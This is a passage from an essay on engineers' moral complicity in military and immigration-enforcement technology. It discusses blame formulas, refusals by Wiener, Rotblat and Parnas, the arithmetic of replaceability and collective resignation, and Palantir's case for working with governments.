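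Kutz's principle also depends on who is acting together. The man who designs control modules acts with his company, so he shares accountability for its sales to mine makers, but he does not necessarily act with the soldiers who lay the mines. A Palantir engineer who spends most of the week in an agency's offices comes much closer to acting with the agency. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) would extend the principle to everyone who participates knowingly, and so to many more suppliers.

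### Three engineers and one air strike

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, require neither a shared aim nor joint action. They think someone is complicit if she voluntarily does something that she knows, or could and should have known, may contribute to another person's wrong. They then ask how much she is to blame. Joseph Reagle, in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their formula as

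blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much the helper contributes to it, and S is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. R is how responsible the helper is, which depends on how freely she acted and what she knew. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes a lot, but R is zero, so he bears no blame. An engineer who detests her client's purpose has an S of zero, but R × B × C may still be large.

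Suppose an air force bombs an apartment building on weak evidence and kills thirty residents. Three engineers had a part in the bombing, and none of them wanted it to happen.

Anna wrote the classifier that labelled the building a weapons store. She knew when she took the job that the air force would attack what her program marked, and few people handled its output before the bomb fell. How much she is to blame depends mainly on whether she should have expected attacks on weak evidence, and she should have if earlier strikes had gone wrong in the same way.

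Ben runs the cloud storage that held the images, along with payroll and hospital records. He is further from the bomb than Anna, but his part may have been more essential. Lepora and Goodin measure how "central" a contribution is by the share of likely routes to the wrong on which it would have been necessary. Suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that the air force would find the building through the classifier, 30 per cent that analysts would pick it out from the stored images, and 10 per cent that an informer would report it. The classifier was necessary only on the first route, or 60 per cent, and the storage on the first two, or 90 per cent. These figures describe the two products, and a colleague might have replaced either engineer. Ben's main defence is that he did not know what the air force kept on his servers. He loses that defence once newspapers report such a use, as they did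 with Microsoft's cloud in 2025, because from then on he could and should have known.

Chloe published an open-source image-processing library years before the war. The air force's program may not run without it, but she could not have foreseen any particular wrong and cannot take the code back. The theologian Barrera describes a traditional view that such an act can be the occasion of someone else's wrong rather than its cause, in which case it may be permissible even if she foresaw the misuse. Chloe's position changes if she learns that a targeting team uses her library and she then fixes a bug at the team's request.

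According to Reagle, consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are joint wrongdoers, not just contributors, while a researcher who only improves face recognition may bear no blame.

The formula cannot produce a real score, because nobody has units for badness or responsibility. Oddly, at least in Reagle's version, badness does not affect the second term, so sharing the purpose of a petty wrong adds as much blame as sharing the purpose of a massacre. The formula is more useful for locating a disagreement. Two people who argue about Ben may find that they agree about the air strike and differ only over what he should have known.

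Complicity does not always mean that a person should refuse. Lepora and Goodin accept that aid workers may have to supply a warlord when the alternative is to let people starve, though they would still call the help an evil. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies the theory to fertility doctors and concludes that complicity creates a duty to respond. A doctor could challenge the practice, reduce her part in it, or openly justify what she is doing while raising her concerns.

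### Whether distance excuses

Ben and Chloe might both say that they were too far away to be responsible. Distance can reduce an engineer's responsibility if it means that she could foresee less, or that more people could have stopped the wrong after she did her part, but physical distance does not reduce it. A programmer in California who writes targeting software may contribute more directly to a strike than a cook at the airbase.

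An engineer's duty to find out how her work will be used can reasonably grow as the work becomes more specific. Someone who writes a compiler need not ask what people build with it, because nobody could write one if every remote contributor had to trace the consequences of her work. But an engineer who adapts a cloud service for a military customer has only that customer to ask about.

Sometimes a company helps to create its employees' ignorance, as Google did when it agreed to supply Gemini to Pentagon networks that it cannot see into. An engineer there could not have known about a particular query, and Lepora and Goodin would not blame her for that. But she can read reports of which uses the agreement permits and learn from them what kinds of wrong she may be contributing to.

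### Research without an application in view

University researchers can offer a more respectable form of the defence from distance by saying that they only do basic research. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, argue that this label shields scientists from moral questions about military work. They selected 7,187 Department of Defense documents, issued between 2007 and 2023, from 46,175 grant calls in a US government database, then used search tools and a statistical topic model to choose which ones to read closely.

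The call for the 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship asks for "blue sky" research and quotes the Defense Department's definition of basic research, which excludes specific applications. But it also requires the work to relate to long-term national security needs, and one of its aims is to train students "for the defense workforce". An army call for historically Black colleges suggests that research on laser sensing could help artillery find its targets. The aims of a field can also change while its label stays the same. In 2016 the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from brain injuries. Later calls sought interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems.

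Widder and colleagues also report that Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the department, counted an autonomous tactical vehicle called Crusher as "non-weapons" research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

The calls show what the department hoped to buy, but not what researchers did with the money or whether any weapon resulted. Widder and colleagues present their reading as indicative and did not measure how common such language is. A mathematician might add a sentence about national security to her proposal, then prove the theorem she had always meant to prove and publish it openly. Researchers also influence the department. In some calls from 2017 and 2018, the department dismissed deep learning, the method behind most current AI, for its "crippling fragility", and in several it barred the method. By 2024, after researchers had embraced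 AI, the department wanted it even in materials science.

The mathematician's defence covers her theorem but not her other contributions, since the programmes also aim to train students and build lasting ties with universities. Widder and colleagues show that "basic" describes a budget category, so a scientist who wants to know what she is supporting has to read the funding call. They do not show that everyone who takes the money shares the blame for a later weapon. Gururaja, a co-author, acknowledges that military funding partly supports his work, though not this study.

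### Implicated subjects and taxpayers

Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia avoid having to prove blame by treating AI researchers as "implicated subjects" rather than accomplices. The benefits they say implicate researchers include grants, high salaries, travel and social status. They advise researchers to refuse military funding and collaboration when they can, and to look for money from civilian science programmes, charitable foundations or professional societies.

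They recognise that a tenured professor can turn down a grant more easily than a doctoral student can, and that protest may be riskier for a foreign student than for a local one. They say researchers who cannot avoid military money should examine how their work serves military agendas and consider collective ways to "sabotage" those agendas. Sabotage goes well beyond refusal. A funder can plan around an open refusal, but has good reason to call secret sabotage a breach of trust.

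Critics of such a broad view of responsibility say it covers every taxpayer. Taxes pay for bombs, and a country's citizens benefit from its power, so a baker is implicated too. *Complicity at a distance* quotes Hannah Arendt's warning, "Where all are guilty, nobody is". If everyone is implicated, being implicated gives an AI researcher no more reason to change jobs than it gives the baker to close his shop.

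The best reply is that the baker has much less choice. He must pay taxes by law, and he cannot choose to fund schools instead of missiles. An engineer applies for her job, contributes a scarce skill to particular projects, and can usually find other work. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia could also reply that they never claimed everybody was guilty. On their view, the baker should do something too, perhaps as a voter. *The social creation of morality and complicity in collective harms* defends using the word "complicity" even for harms that people cannot avoid contributing to when they take part in society.

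But this reply distinguishes the engineer from the baker by how freely each acts and how much each contributes, which are the questions Lepora and Goodin ask. A researcher who accepts the idea of implication may conclude that military AI is partly her concern. To decide whether to refuse a grant, she still needs to know what it would support and what she would lose by refusing.

### Wiener, Rotblat and Parnas

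Some people refuse mainly because they cannot bring themselves to do the work, rather than because of a theory of blame. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide*, a review of 58 articles about health workers, finds that many writers regard acting against one's conscience as self-betrayal that can lead to guilt and burnout. But people's consciences differ, and some engineers feel a moral duty to serve their country. An appeal to conscience may therefore excuse one person without giving anyone else a reason to stop. Three well-known scientists who refused also gave reasons that others could examine.

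During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener developed a prototype of an automatic anti-aircraft gun. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a paper he had written for the government on guided missiles. In *A Scientist Rebels*, Wiener (1947) refused. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that providing scientific information "is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought scientists who worked on weapons gave unlimited power to the people they trusted least. He also wrote that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect anyone at home.

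Wiener was wrong about the missiles, since missiles have shot down other missiles over Kyiv. But his argument about handing power to people he did not trust does not depend on that prediction. He conceded that he could protest only "pro forma", because the company could get the paper elsewhere. In *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called the refusal honourable but of limited use. Wiener's letter at least raised the moral question in public and let other scientists decide for themselves, as he had wanted.

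The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the atomic bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 memoir, he recalls hearing General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Soviet soldiers were then dying every day fighting Germany. Late that year it became clear that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing him of spying. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but he still had to promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving before he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

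Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed on the Manhattan Project. Most often they said they wanted to find out whether the physics would work. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. His departure did not stop the bomb, and because he had to keep quiet, it could not persuade anyone else to leave. But he was consistent, because he left when his reason for joining no longer applied. He spent the rest of his research career on medical physics and campaigned against nuclear weapons. He was not an absolute pacifist, and forty years later he admitted that he might do the same again in a similar situation.

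David Parnas was a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel, at $1,000 a day, to advise on the computers for Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield. He resigned within weeks on technical grounds. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why nobody could trust the software.

A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers can test a few loads and calculate the rest. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can work in a million situations and fail in the next one. A large program can also enter far too many states for anyone to test them all. Programmers normally make military software dependable by testing it in realistic conditions and repairing it in the field. The missile shield would have had to work the first time, against unfamiliar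 weapons and decoys, with parts of its own network destroyed, in a war too short for repairs.

Some computer scientists answered that a problem nobody has solved may still be solvable. Supporters of the shield could also say that even an imperfect one would have made an attack riskier for the Soviet Union. But Parnas was judging Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He argued that nobody could ever be confident the shield would work, which would be true even if it did work in an attack. The United States never built it. Anthropic made a similar objection to using Claude in autonomous weapons. Anyone who refuses for this reason should be ready to reconsider if the evidence changes.

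### What professional codes require

Parnas thought he had a professional duty to resign. Stanford University's case study *Obligations* lists his three rules: professionals must take responsibility for their own actions, must not ignore moral standards, and must make sure they are solving a real problem and not just pleasing their superiors.

Under the Association for Computing Machinery's current code, from 2018, members should avoid harm, but the code does not forbid weapons. If a system is meant to cause harm, the people responsible must ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and keep it to a minimum. Members must also report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing. The code has no test for which wars or deportations are justified, so two members who follow it carefully could disagree about whether to work on the same missile.

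Engineering codes typically require members to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, but do not specify which public. A missile designer may protect the people of her own country by endangering the people of another. The ACM's code treats everyone as a stakeholder in computing, which makes it harder to ignore foreigners, but it does not explain how to weigh their safety against that of people at home.

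The codes are clearer about honesty. The joint software engineering code of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society requires engineers to approve software only if they have good reason to believe it is safe and meets its specification. An engineer who thinks a targeting system fails that test should not approve it, whatever she thinks of the war. But most software jobs do not require a licence or membership of a professional society, so an engineer who breaks the code is unlikely to be punished under it.

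*Excuses, excuses* argues that AI developers are central to the business of AI but have little standing as moral agents, and that this is unjustified. A code of ethics can strengthen an employee's standing by giving her something more official than her own opinion to cite in a meeting, but she still has to decide for herself whether to refuse.

### Blanket and selective refusal

A blanket refusal rules out all work for a type of client, even software for military hospitals. It suits someone who thinks the institution is unjust. It may also suit someone who doubts she would keep to a narrower rule once her salary and colleagues depended on her breaking it. Some people add that even harmless work frees money and staff for harmful work, since an army that spends less on payroll can buy more missiles. But this argument is too broad, because it implies that selling the army bread is also wrong.

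Parnas refused selectively. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, a 1987 interview, he said that he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country. He did not rule out working on other weapons again, and he approved of developing ones precise enough to hit armed forces without hurting anyone else. He wanted no more contracts with the US military, which he thought would misuse even reasonable weapons, but he would consider work that made a smaller country such as Canada more secure. He had also once worked with the navy's own scientists to help stop a badly designed navy computer, which he could not have done if he had refused all military work.

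Selective refusal requires more information, and the engineer must be able to separate the work she accepts from the work she rejects. An engineer who writes software for one missile can ask to move to another project, but one who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for every customer, so she has no military project to turn down. Selective refusal can also become a way to avoid thinking about the rest of the job, as with the university that built Crusher but left off the guns. An engineer can check for this by asking whether the use she rejects depends on the part she still builds.

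### The charge of free-riding

Critics say it is unfair for people to refuse to build weapons or work for the police while still relying on the army and police for protection. Their objection rests on the principle that when people accept burdens to produce a shared benefit, those who enjoy the benefit owe their share of the burdens. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic version of this principle in 1955.

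Refusers can answer the charge of free-riding by saying that they already pay their share through taxes. Nobody calls a nurse a free-rider for not building missiles. A critic might reply that few people have engineers' skills, and that the country would have no modern defence if all engineers refused. That argument would be strong if such a mass refusal were close to happening. But it does not show that each engineer owes this work while plenty of others are willing to do it, just as a shortage of surgeons would not oblige every talented student to study medicine.

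Some refusers deny that the work protects anyone. Parnas thought the missile shield would provoke other countries to build more nuclear weapons, so in his view he was not benefiting from work he left to others. An engineer who thinks deportations make her city less safe can make the same argument about immigration enforcement. The argument is good if the factual claim is true, but Wiener's mistake about guided missiles shows that even a brilliant refuser can be confidently wrong. National defence also protects people whether they want it or not, and it is doubtful that anyone owes anything in return for a benefit she could not decline.

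The charge is most serious against people who think that a country needs weapons and that other people should have to build them. Parnas came close to this view when he said he kept no weapons at home because "I trust the police to protect me". But he was open about relying on other people's weapons, and he agreed with Einstein that refusing to work on weapons could sometimes leave the world to its worst enemies. Countries with conscription have often asked conscientious objectors to do civilian service instead, and an engineer who refuses military work can likewise use her skills to serve the public in another way, as Rotblat did in medicine. If she accepts that somebody must build the air defences that protect her, she has no good reason to treat the people who build them as her moral inferiors.

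## Whether a refusal matters if someone else takes the job

Wiener and Rotblat did not stop the weapons they refused to work on. An engineer who turns down a job on a targeting system today may give up a salary without making anyone safer from attack, because the next candidate may do the work just as well.

### George the chemist

The standard example of this problem comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. When George says he objects to chemical warfare, the older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no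 such scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

Utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever has the best results overall, seems to imply that George should accept the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams doubts that this answer is right, and doubts even more that it is obviously right. He thinks each of us is specially responsible for our own actions rather than other people's, and that utilitarians cannot make sense of integrity because they leave this out.

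Jonathan Glover defended judging actions by their results, but he thought people who say "someone else will do it" usually get the results wrong. His 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses a scientist much like George. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to research chemical and biological weapons, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he doesn't.

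Glover considers the other effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down weapons work can look for useful research, while the other candidates probably don't choose their work by how useful it is. His refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he instead took the job and worked as slowly as he could without getting sacked, he would have to deceive the people around him for years, and Glover doubts that anyone can easily confine so much dishonesty to one part of his life.

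Glover concedes that these side effects may not outweigh the case for accepting if the scientist has little influence, a large family to support and hardly any prospect of other work. George is nearly in that position, but most software engineers are not, so they have less reason to accept on those grounds.

### The arithmetic of replacement

Suppose an engineer would do harm h in a post and a replacement would do harm k. If she refuses, the employer fills the post with probability r. On average, her refusal prevents

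h − r × k

Let h be 100, in arbitrary units, and let r be 0.9. If the replacement is just like her, k is also 100 and refusing prevents 100 − 90 = 10. If the replacement is keener, like George's rival, and does 120, refusing makes matters worse by 8, because 0.9 × 120 is 108. If the replacement is less able and does only 70, refusing prevents 100 − 63 = 37.

Employers usually offer a job to the person they think will do it best. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, pointed out in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that the next candidate is often much less suitable. Whether that makes k smaller depends on whether the harm comes from the software working well or from its mistakes. A less able replacement will do less harm building a program that finds peaceful protesters for arrest, because it will work less well, but will probably do more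 harm building a classifier that can mistake schools for barracks. Many military jobs carry both dangers, so an engineer may not know whether her skill is a reason to accept or to refuse.

The philosopher William MacAskill applied this reasoning to career choice in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014). He imagines a charity worker, Sophie, who saves ten lives a week. If her replacement would have saved nine, she saves only one more by taking the job. MacAskill's main argument is that people can often do more good by earning a high salary and giving much of it away. He extends this to "morally controversial" careers, including work for arms companies. If Sophie does no more harm in such a job than the person who would otherwise have had it, her donations are a clear gain.

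MacAskill points out that replacing one engineer with another can change who dies even if the number of deaths stays the same. Two engineers may write classifiers that each cause thirty wrongful deaths, but the classifiers will make different mistakes and kill different people. The people killed by the first engineer's classifier would have lived if she had refused. MacAskill thinks her choice can still be justified if she does not intend the harm and either reduces the total number of deaths or does far more good with her money. The second justification does not apply if she spends her salary on herself. MacAskill compares it to bombing a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die.

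The formula should also include what the engineer does instead. Suppose she faces the keener replacement, refuses, and takes a civilian job in which she does 15 units of good. The overall result improves from −8 to 7. But if the replacement would otherwise have written hospital software that did 5 units of good, his move loses 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units on average, and the gain shrinks to 2.5. Somebody else may then take the hospital job. Todd (2012) argued in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* that comparing oneself with a single replacement is too simple, since each replacement sets off another. Nobody can trace these replacements very far, and an engineer should not rely much on a gain as small as 2.5.

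### What the labour market does

People who say that someone else will do the job usually assume that engineers who refuse are fully replaced. In an ordinary labour market, they are only partly replaced. When an engineer withdraws, employers have slightly fewer people to choose from and have to pay slightly more. Higher pay attracts some engineers from other work, but it also makes employers give up some posts.

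How the loss divides depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which the number of willing workers rises when pay rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which the number of posts falls. One fewer willing worker then reduces employment by

d / (s + d)

In a market with 1,000 engineers, where s is 2 and d is 0.5, pay rises by 0.4 per cent if ten engineers (1 per cent) refuse to work there any longer. The higher pay attracts eight more workers (0.8 per cent) and leads employers to cut two posts (0.2 per cent). Each refusal removes 0.2 of a job on average, so r is 0.8. At that value, refusal is no longer harmful even with the keener replacement.

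| Replacement | Harm prevented if r = 0.9 | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (k = 100) | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Keener (k = 120) | −8 | 4 | 40 |
| Less able (k = 70) | 37 | 44 | 65 |

The elasticities in this example are invented. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* found little research on the real values in particular industries. In theory, one extra willing worker adds between zero and one job, and exactly half a job if supply and demand are equally elastic. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, commenting on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, estimated that the number is usually between 0.2 and 0.8. That estimate also puts r between 0.2 and 0.8, well short of certain replacement.

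These are averages for a whole market, and a particular post can differ greatly from them. An attractive job with a hundred good applicants will be filled, but a contractor offering duller work may end up one engineer short. When employers give up posts, they are also likely to give up the ones they value least, which may not be the ones the engineer objected to.

Government pay scales also affect whether a refusal matters. The War Department advertised its mission engineer post within a fixed salary range. If it has more suitable applicants than posts, one refusal changes nothing. If it has too few, it cannot keep raising its offer until somebody accepts, and the post may stay empty. Security clearances also make people harder to replace at short notice. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of someone who already holds a clearance when a national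 crisis begins and may be the only person available in time.

Some companies have no fixed number of posts and hire everyone who is good enough. Kuhn argues that if an engineer turns down such a company, nobody takes her place and the company is one person smaller. Paul Christiano, another commenter on the essay, was less sure, because he expected the company's hiring standard to fall as people leave the field and rise as they enter it. A refusal would then eventually let in somebody who would previously have failed the interview, and r would be nearer to the ordinary market figure.

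An engineer can start to estimate r by asking the employer what it would do if it could not hire her, as 80,000 Hours suggests. A recruiter has reasons to flatter a candidate, so she should also find out how long the post has been open and how many people have the skills it requires.

### Refusing together

An employer can run out of replacements if enough people resign. Suppose 100 specialists work on a surveillance system, and 50 other people in the country are able and willing to do the job. If up to 50 specialists resign, the employer can replace them all, so r, the share of those resigning who are replaced, is 1. If 80 resign, 30 posts stay empty and r falls to 50/80, or 0.625. If all 100 resign, r falls to 0.5.

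With h and k both at 100, the 80 who resign together prevent 8,000 − 5,000 = 3,000 units of harm, although the first 50 resignations alone would have prevented none. Even if every replacement were keener, with k at 120, the resignations would still prevent 2,000. Employee leverage therefore depends heavily on how scarce replacements are, and layoffs weaken it.

The example assumes that the employer cannot train new people. Over a few years it usually can, and higher pay will persuade some engineers to learn the skill. A joint refusal may therefore be more likely to delay a system than to prevent it. Delay is still valuable if a legislature is about to regulate the system or a war is about to end.

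The harm also doesn't always shrink in proportion to the number of engineers. Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An election has an absolute threshold, because a candidate who is one vote short loses completely. With the other kind, harm builds up gradually, in amounts too small for anyone to notice. During a power shortage, for example, one household's heater might lengthen everybody's blackout by a hundredth of a second.

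A software project has an absolute threshold if the client will cancel it when the team becomes too small. To estimate how much harm her refusal would prevent, an engineer has to multiply the chance that it will bring the team below the minimum by the harm the whole project would do. If the project would do 2,000 units of harm, refusing prevents 40 units on average when that chance is one in 50, and 2 units when it is one in 1,000. If she knows that enough colleagues will stay whatever she does, refusing prevents no harm.

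Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why acts that change nothing by themselves are a problem for people who judge acts by results. They can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, yet many such acts can together do great harm. Nefsky (2023) calls this "the problem of collective impact" and also finds it in consumers' choices about goods produced by exploited workers. Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, discusses groups whose members together bring about a worse result that none of them could have changed alone. Engineers can partly address the problem by talking to one another. An engineer who can do nothing alone may be able to agree with 60 colleagues to leave if the others do.

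Glover answered the gradual cases with a story in which a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but all the bowls are empty. Glover concludes that if a hundred such acts together do a noticeable harm, each person has done a hundredth of it.

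In Jonathan Glover's example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit makes a perceptible difference to any villager, but together they take all the food. By the same reasoning, an engineer whose code makes a phone-tracking system imperceptibly more accurate cannot dismiss her part because it is small. The example does not answer the objection that someone else would do her job if she refused, because if a bandit stays at home and a neighbour takes his place, the villagers still go hungry.

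### An excuse for anything

Glover pointed out that a hired killer or the overseer of a gas chamber could also use the scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work, since employers can find people for those jobs too. *If you want to do the most good*, a post on Oxford's Uehiro blog, makes the same complaint about MacAskill's argument, which it says has "no moral limit to what it can justify".

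MacAskill tried to limit the argument by excluding "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, partly because decent people could hardly bring themselves to do such work and partly because it would discredit their cause. A post on Oxford's Uehiro blog replies that people who think well of themselves have committed terrible crimes, and that drug cartels win admirers by giving out toys and building schools. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a better boundary in a comment. He argued that replaceability can count for a law-abiding banker, who causes harm indirectly if at all, but not for a hit man, who violates someone's rights directly.

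Chappell's distinction would make it easier for an engineer on an army's payroll system to defend her work by saying that someone else would do it than for an engineer who writes software to pick out civilians for killing. The distinction is less helpful for a targeting system meant for lawful strikes, where the engineer's code contributes to some wrongful deaths through other people's decisions. The blog's author doubted that sharing the work makes enough difference, and imagined ten hit men who each give the same victim a dose of poison that is harmless alone but lethal when combined with the others.

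A simpler reply to the hired killer is that the formula measures what a refusal prevents, and someone can do wrong without changing the outcome. If a hit man is about to shoot a man, 80,000 Hours notes, it is still wrong for someone else to shoot him a moment earlier. In the same way, an engineer can be complicit in a strike that would have gone ahead without her. Someone who cares only about outcomes will reject this, but most moral theories take other things into account too.

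80,000 Hours had popularised the argument but became warier of it. In 2015 Todd apologised that the charity had sometimes used a "misleadingly simple" version to partly defend harmful jobs. People had concluded that the harm they would do did not matter because they were replaceable. He replied that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm". MacAskill himself helped to write 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect to do more good overall. The article warns that people overestimate such benefits, especially when they also stand to gain money or status, and that a similar but less harmful job is often almost as good. It allows exceptions in emergencies, and gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran munitions factories for the Nazis inefficiently and saved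 1,200 Jewish workers.

### Integrity and example

Glover was unimpressed by Williams's appeal to integrity. He thought people who refuse to do something they find wrong, when others suffer as a result, may care too much about their own virtue, and that we can admire someone's character without thinking she chose rightly. MacAskill adds that integrity is sometimes a reason to take the distasteful job. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed how strongly Engels held his beliefs.

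Engels's job served the cause he cared about most, whereas George's would serve his family and would slow chemical weapons work only by keeping a keener man out of the post. Williams did not think integrity outweighs everything. In his other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, and if he refuses, soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. An engineer can therefore consistently say that she would take a job she hated to save nineteen people, but not to slow a laboratory's work slightly.

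Glover also thought a principled refusal could influence other scientists, but Williams thought George's would not, because hardly anyone would know about it and other chemists had probably made up their minds. Both could be right, since the effect depends on who hears about the refusal. Wiener's letter could reach other scientists because it was public, whereas Rotblat left silently.

Glover uses the word "spiral" for cases where each person's choice makes the next person more likely to follow, as when savers abandon a currency. A few early refusals could start one, as Beilinson seems to have hoped when he urged mathematicians to shun the NSA. But Glover admits that nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, so an engineer who refuses a job cannot count on starting one.

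A public refusal can also change what the replacement does. After Anthropic refused, OpenAI quickly made a deal with the Pentagon. This looks like almost perfect replacement, but the backlash led OpenAI to negotiate tighter limits on surveillance. In the formula, the refusal did not lower r, but the publicity around it may have lowered k.

### The same sum for people who accept

Replaceability also counts against people who take a job to do good in it. Suppose an engineer joins an immigration agency because she would handle its data more carefully than the next applicant. By the same formula, joining prevents r × k − h units of harm. If she would do 100 units of harm (h), the next applicant would do 120 (k), and the chance of the post being filled without her (r) is 0.9, she prevents 8. If r is really 0.8, she adds 4, because the post was more likely to stay empty than she thought. If the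 next applicant is as careful as she is, taking the job prevents no harm at either value of r.

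## The case for working inside

Many engineers who work for an army or an immigration agency think the institution is necessary and that they help it do its work well. They don't see the job as harm they have to offset. Others take the job out of duty to their country, or because they believe elected governments, not engineers, should set policy. Some dislike what the client does and take the job to restrain it. An engineer can accept any one of these arguments and reject the rest.

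### Institutions that have to exist

In *Reflections on Palantir*, Qureshi starts from the fact that people with guns defend the United States and that the police have to enforce the law. He notes that even people who are uneasy about policing are quick to call the police after a burglary. Since these institutions have to exist, he thinks refusing to deal with any of them is "an abdication of responsibility", and that giving them software that works is worthwhile even though they sometimes do wrong. He opposed the Iraq war but had no objection to Palantir helping the military.

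His main evidence is that Palantir's software helped to stop several terrorist attacks, which he thinks vindicates the company. He cannot give details, so readers cannot check whether the attacks would otherwise have succeeded.

The evidence is firmer that good tools are hard to replace. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces an internal Palantir wiki page from spring 2025. According to the page, ICE's investigative branch dropped Palantir's FALCON software in late 2022, when almost 3,700 people were using it, and switched to a program of its own. Two years later, the new program had only a very small fraction as many users. Palantir is describing a rival product, but the episode suggests that an agency can go without a good tool for years. That is a real loss if the investigators were looking for traffickers. An opponent of deportations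 could conclude instead that withholding good software works.

A country may need an institution without needing everything the institution does. Almost everyone accepts some immigration enforcement, but that does not resolve whether anyone should help deport a settled family faster. Qureshi himself warns that his position can become "a fully general argument for doing whatever the power structure wants", with engineers merely amplifying what an agency already does. He says there is no general answer and that each case needs its own judgement.

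An engineer can test whether she is judging each case by naming a government project she would turn down. Palantir's rule, as Qureshi describes it, was to work with most such organisations unless they were "clearly bad", and to trust democracy to improve them. This comes close to the general argument, because few agencies in a democracy are clearly bad as a whole, and the harm often comes from a single programme.

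### A debt to the country

Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, its head of corporate affairs, argue in their book *The Technological Republic* that engineers have a duty to help defend their country. *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 22-point summary of the book that the company posted in April. Public money paid for the research behind rockets, satellites and medicines, and the software industry grew out of the same partnership with government. Karp and Zamiska think Silicon Valley therefore owes a "moral debt", but has spent decades building apps instead. They expect America's adversaries to build AI weapons without pausing to debate them. They would also consider ending the all-volunteer army, so that everyone shares the risk of war.

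An engineer can reply, as she can to the charge of free-riding, that she pays her share through taxes or other public service. To establish that she owes military work in particular, Karp and Zamiska need to show that the country is dangerously short of it. That is easier to believe of Ukraine or Taiwan than of the United States, which has the world's largest military budget. Many engineers in America are citizens of other countries. Qureshi, for example, joined Palantir partly to get a green card.

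Palantir won $128 million in new federal contracts in September 2025, its best month on record, according to The Washington Post's *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). The company therefore has an obvious interest in persuading engineers that they have a patriotic duty to do this work, although being paid for the work does not disprove the duty, since soldiers are paid too.

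The argument is most persuasive when applied to soldiers the country has already sent to fight. Karp and Zamiska think citizens can keep debating a war while giving those soldiers the best equipment. An engineer who opposes the war could agree and work on body armour or battlefield medicine. Building a better weapon is harder for her to justify, because it would also help to win a war she thinks unjust. A duty to defend the country from foreign enemies does not by itself imply a duty to help deport people. Karp defends that work on other grounds, and told The Washington Post that unfettered immigration had depressed working-class wages in Europe.

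### Deferring to an elected government

In a 2020 letter to investors, quoted by Input, Karp wrote that Silicon Valley's engineers may know more than most people about software but not about "what justice requires". Ryan Beiermeister, a Palantir product manager, likewise told Pressman (2019), in *Controversial Startup Palantir Denies Assisting ICE With Family Separations*, that Silicon Valley should not pick winners and losers and that she wanted democracy to correct itself. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder who still held shares, agreed "within limits". He told protesters to persuade people to change the law, and said the company would then work with the new law.

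This is a serious objection to a supplier that wants to control how a government uses what it has bought. It has less force against an engineer who resigns, because the government keeps its policy and can hire somebody else. Elected officials have the authority to set deportation policy, but that doesn't entitle them to a particular person's labour.

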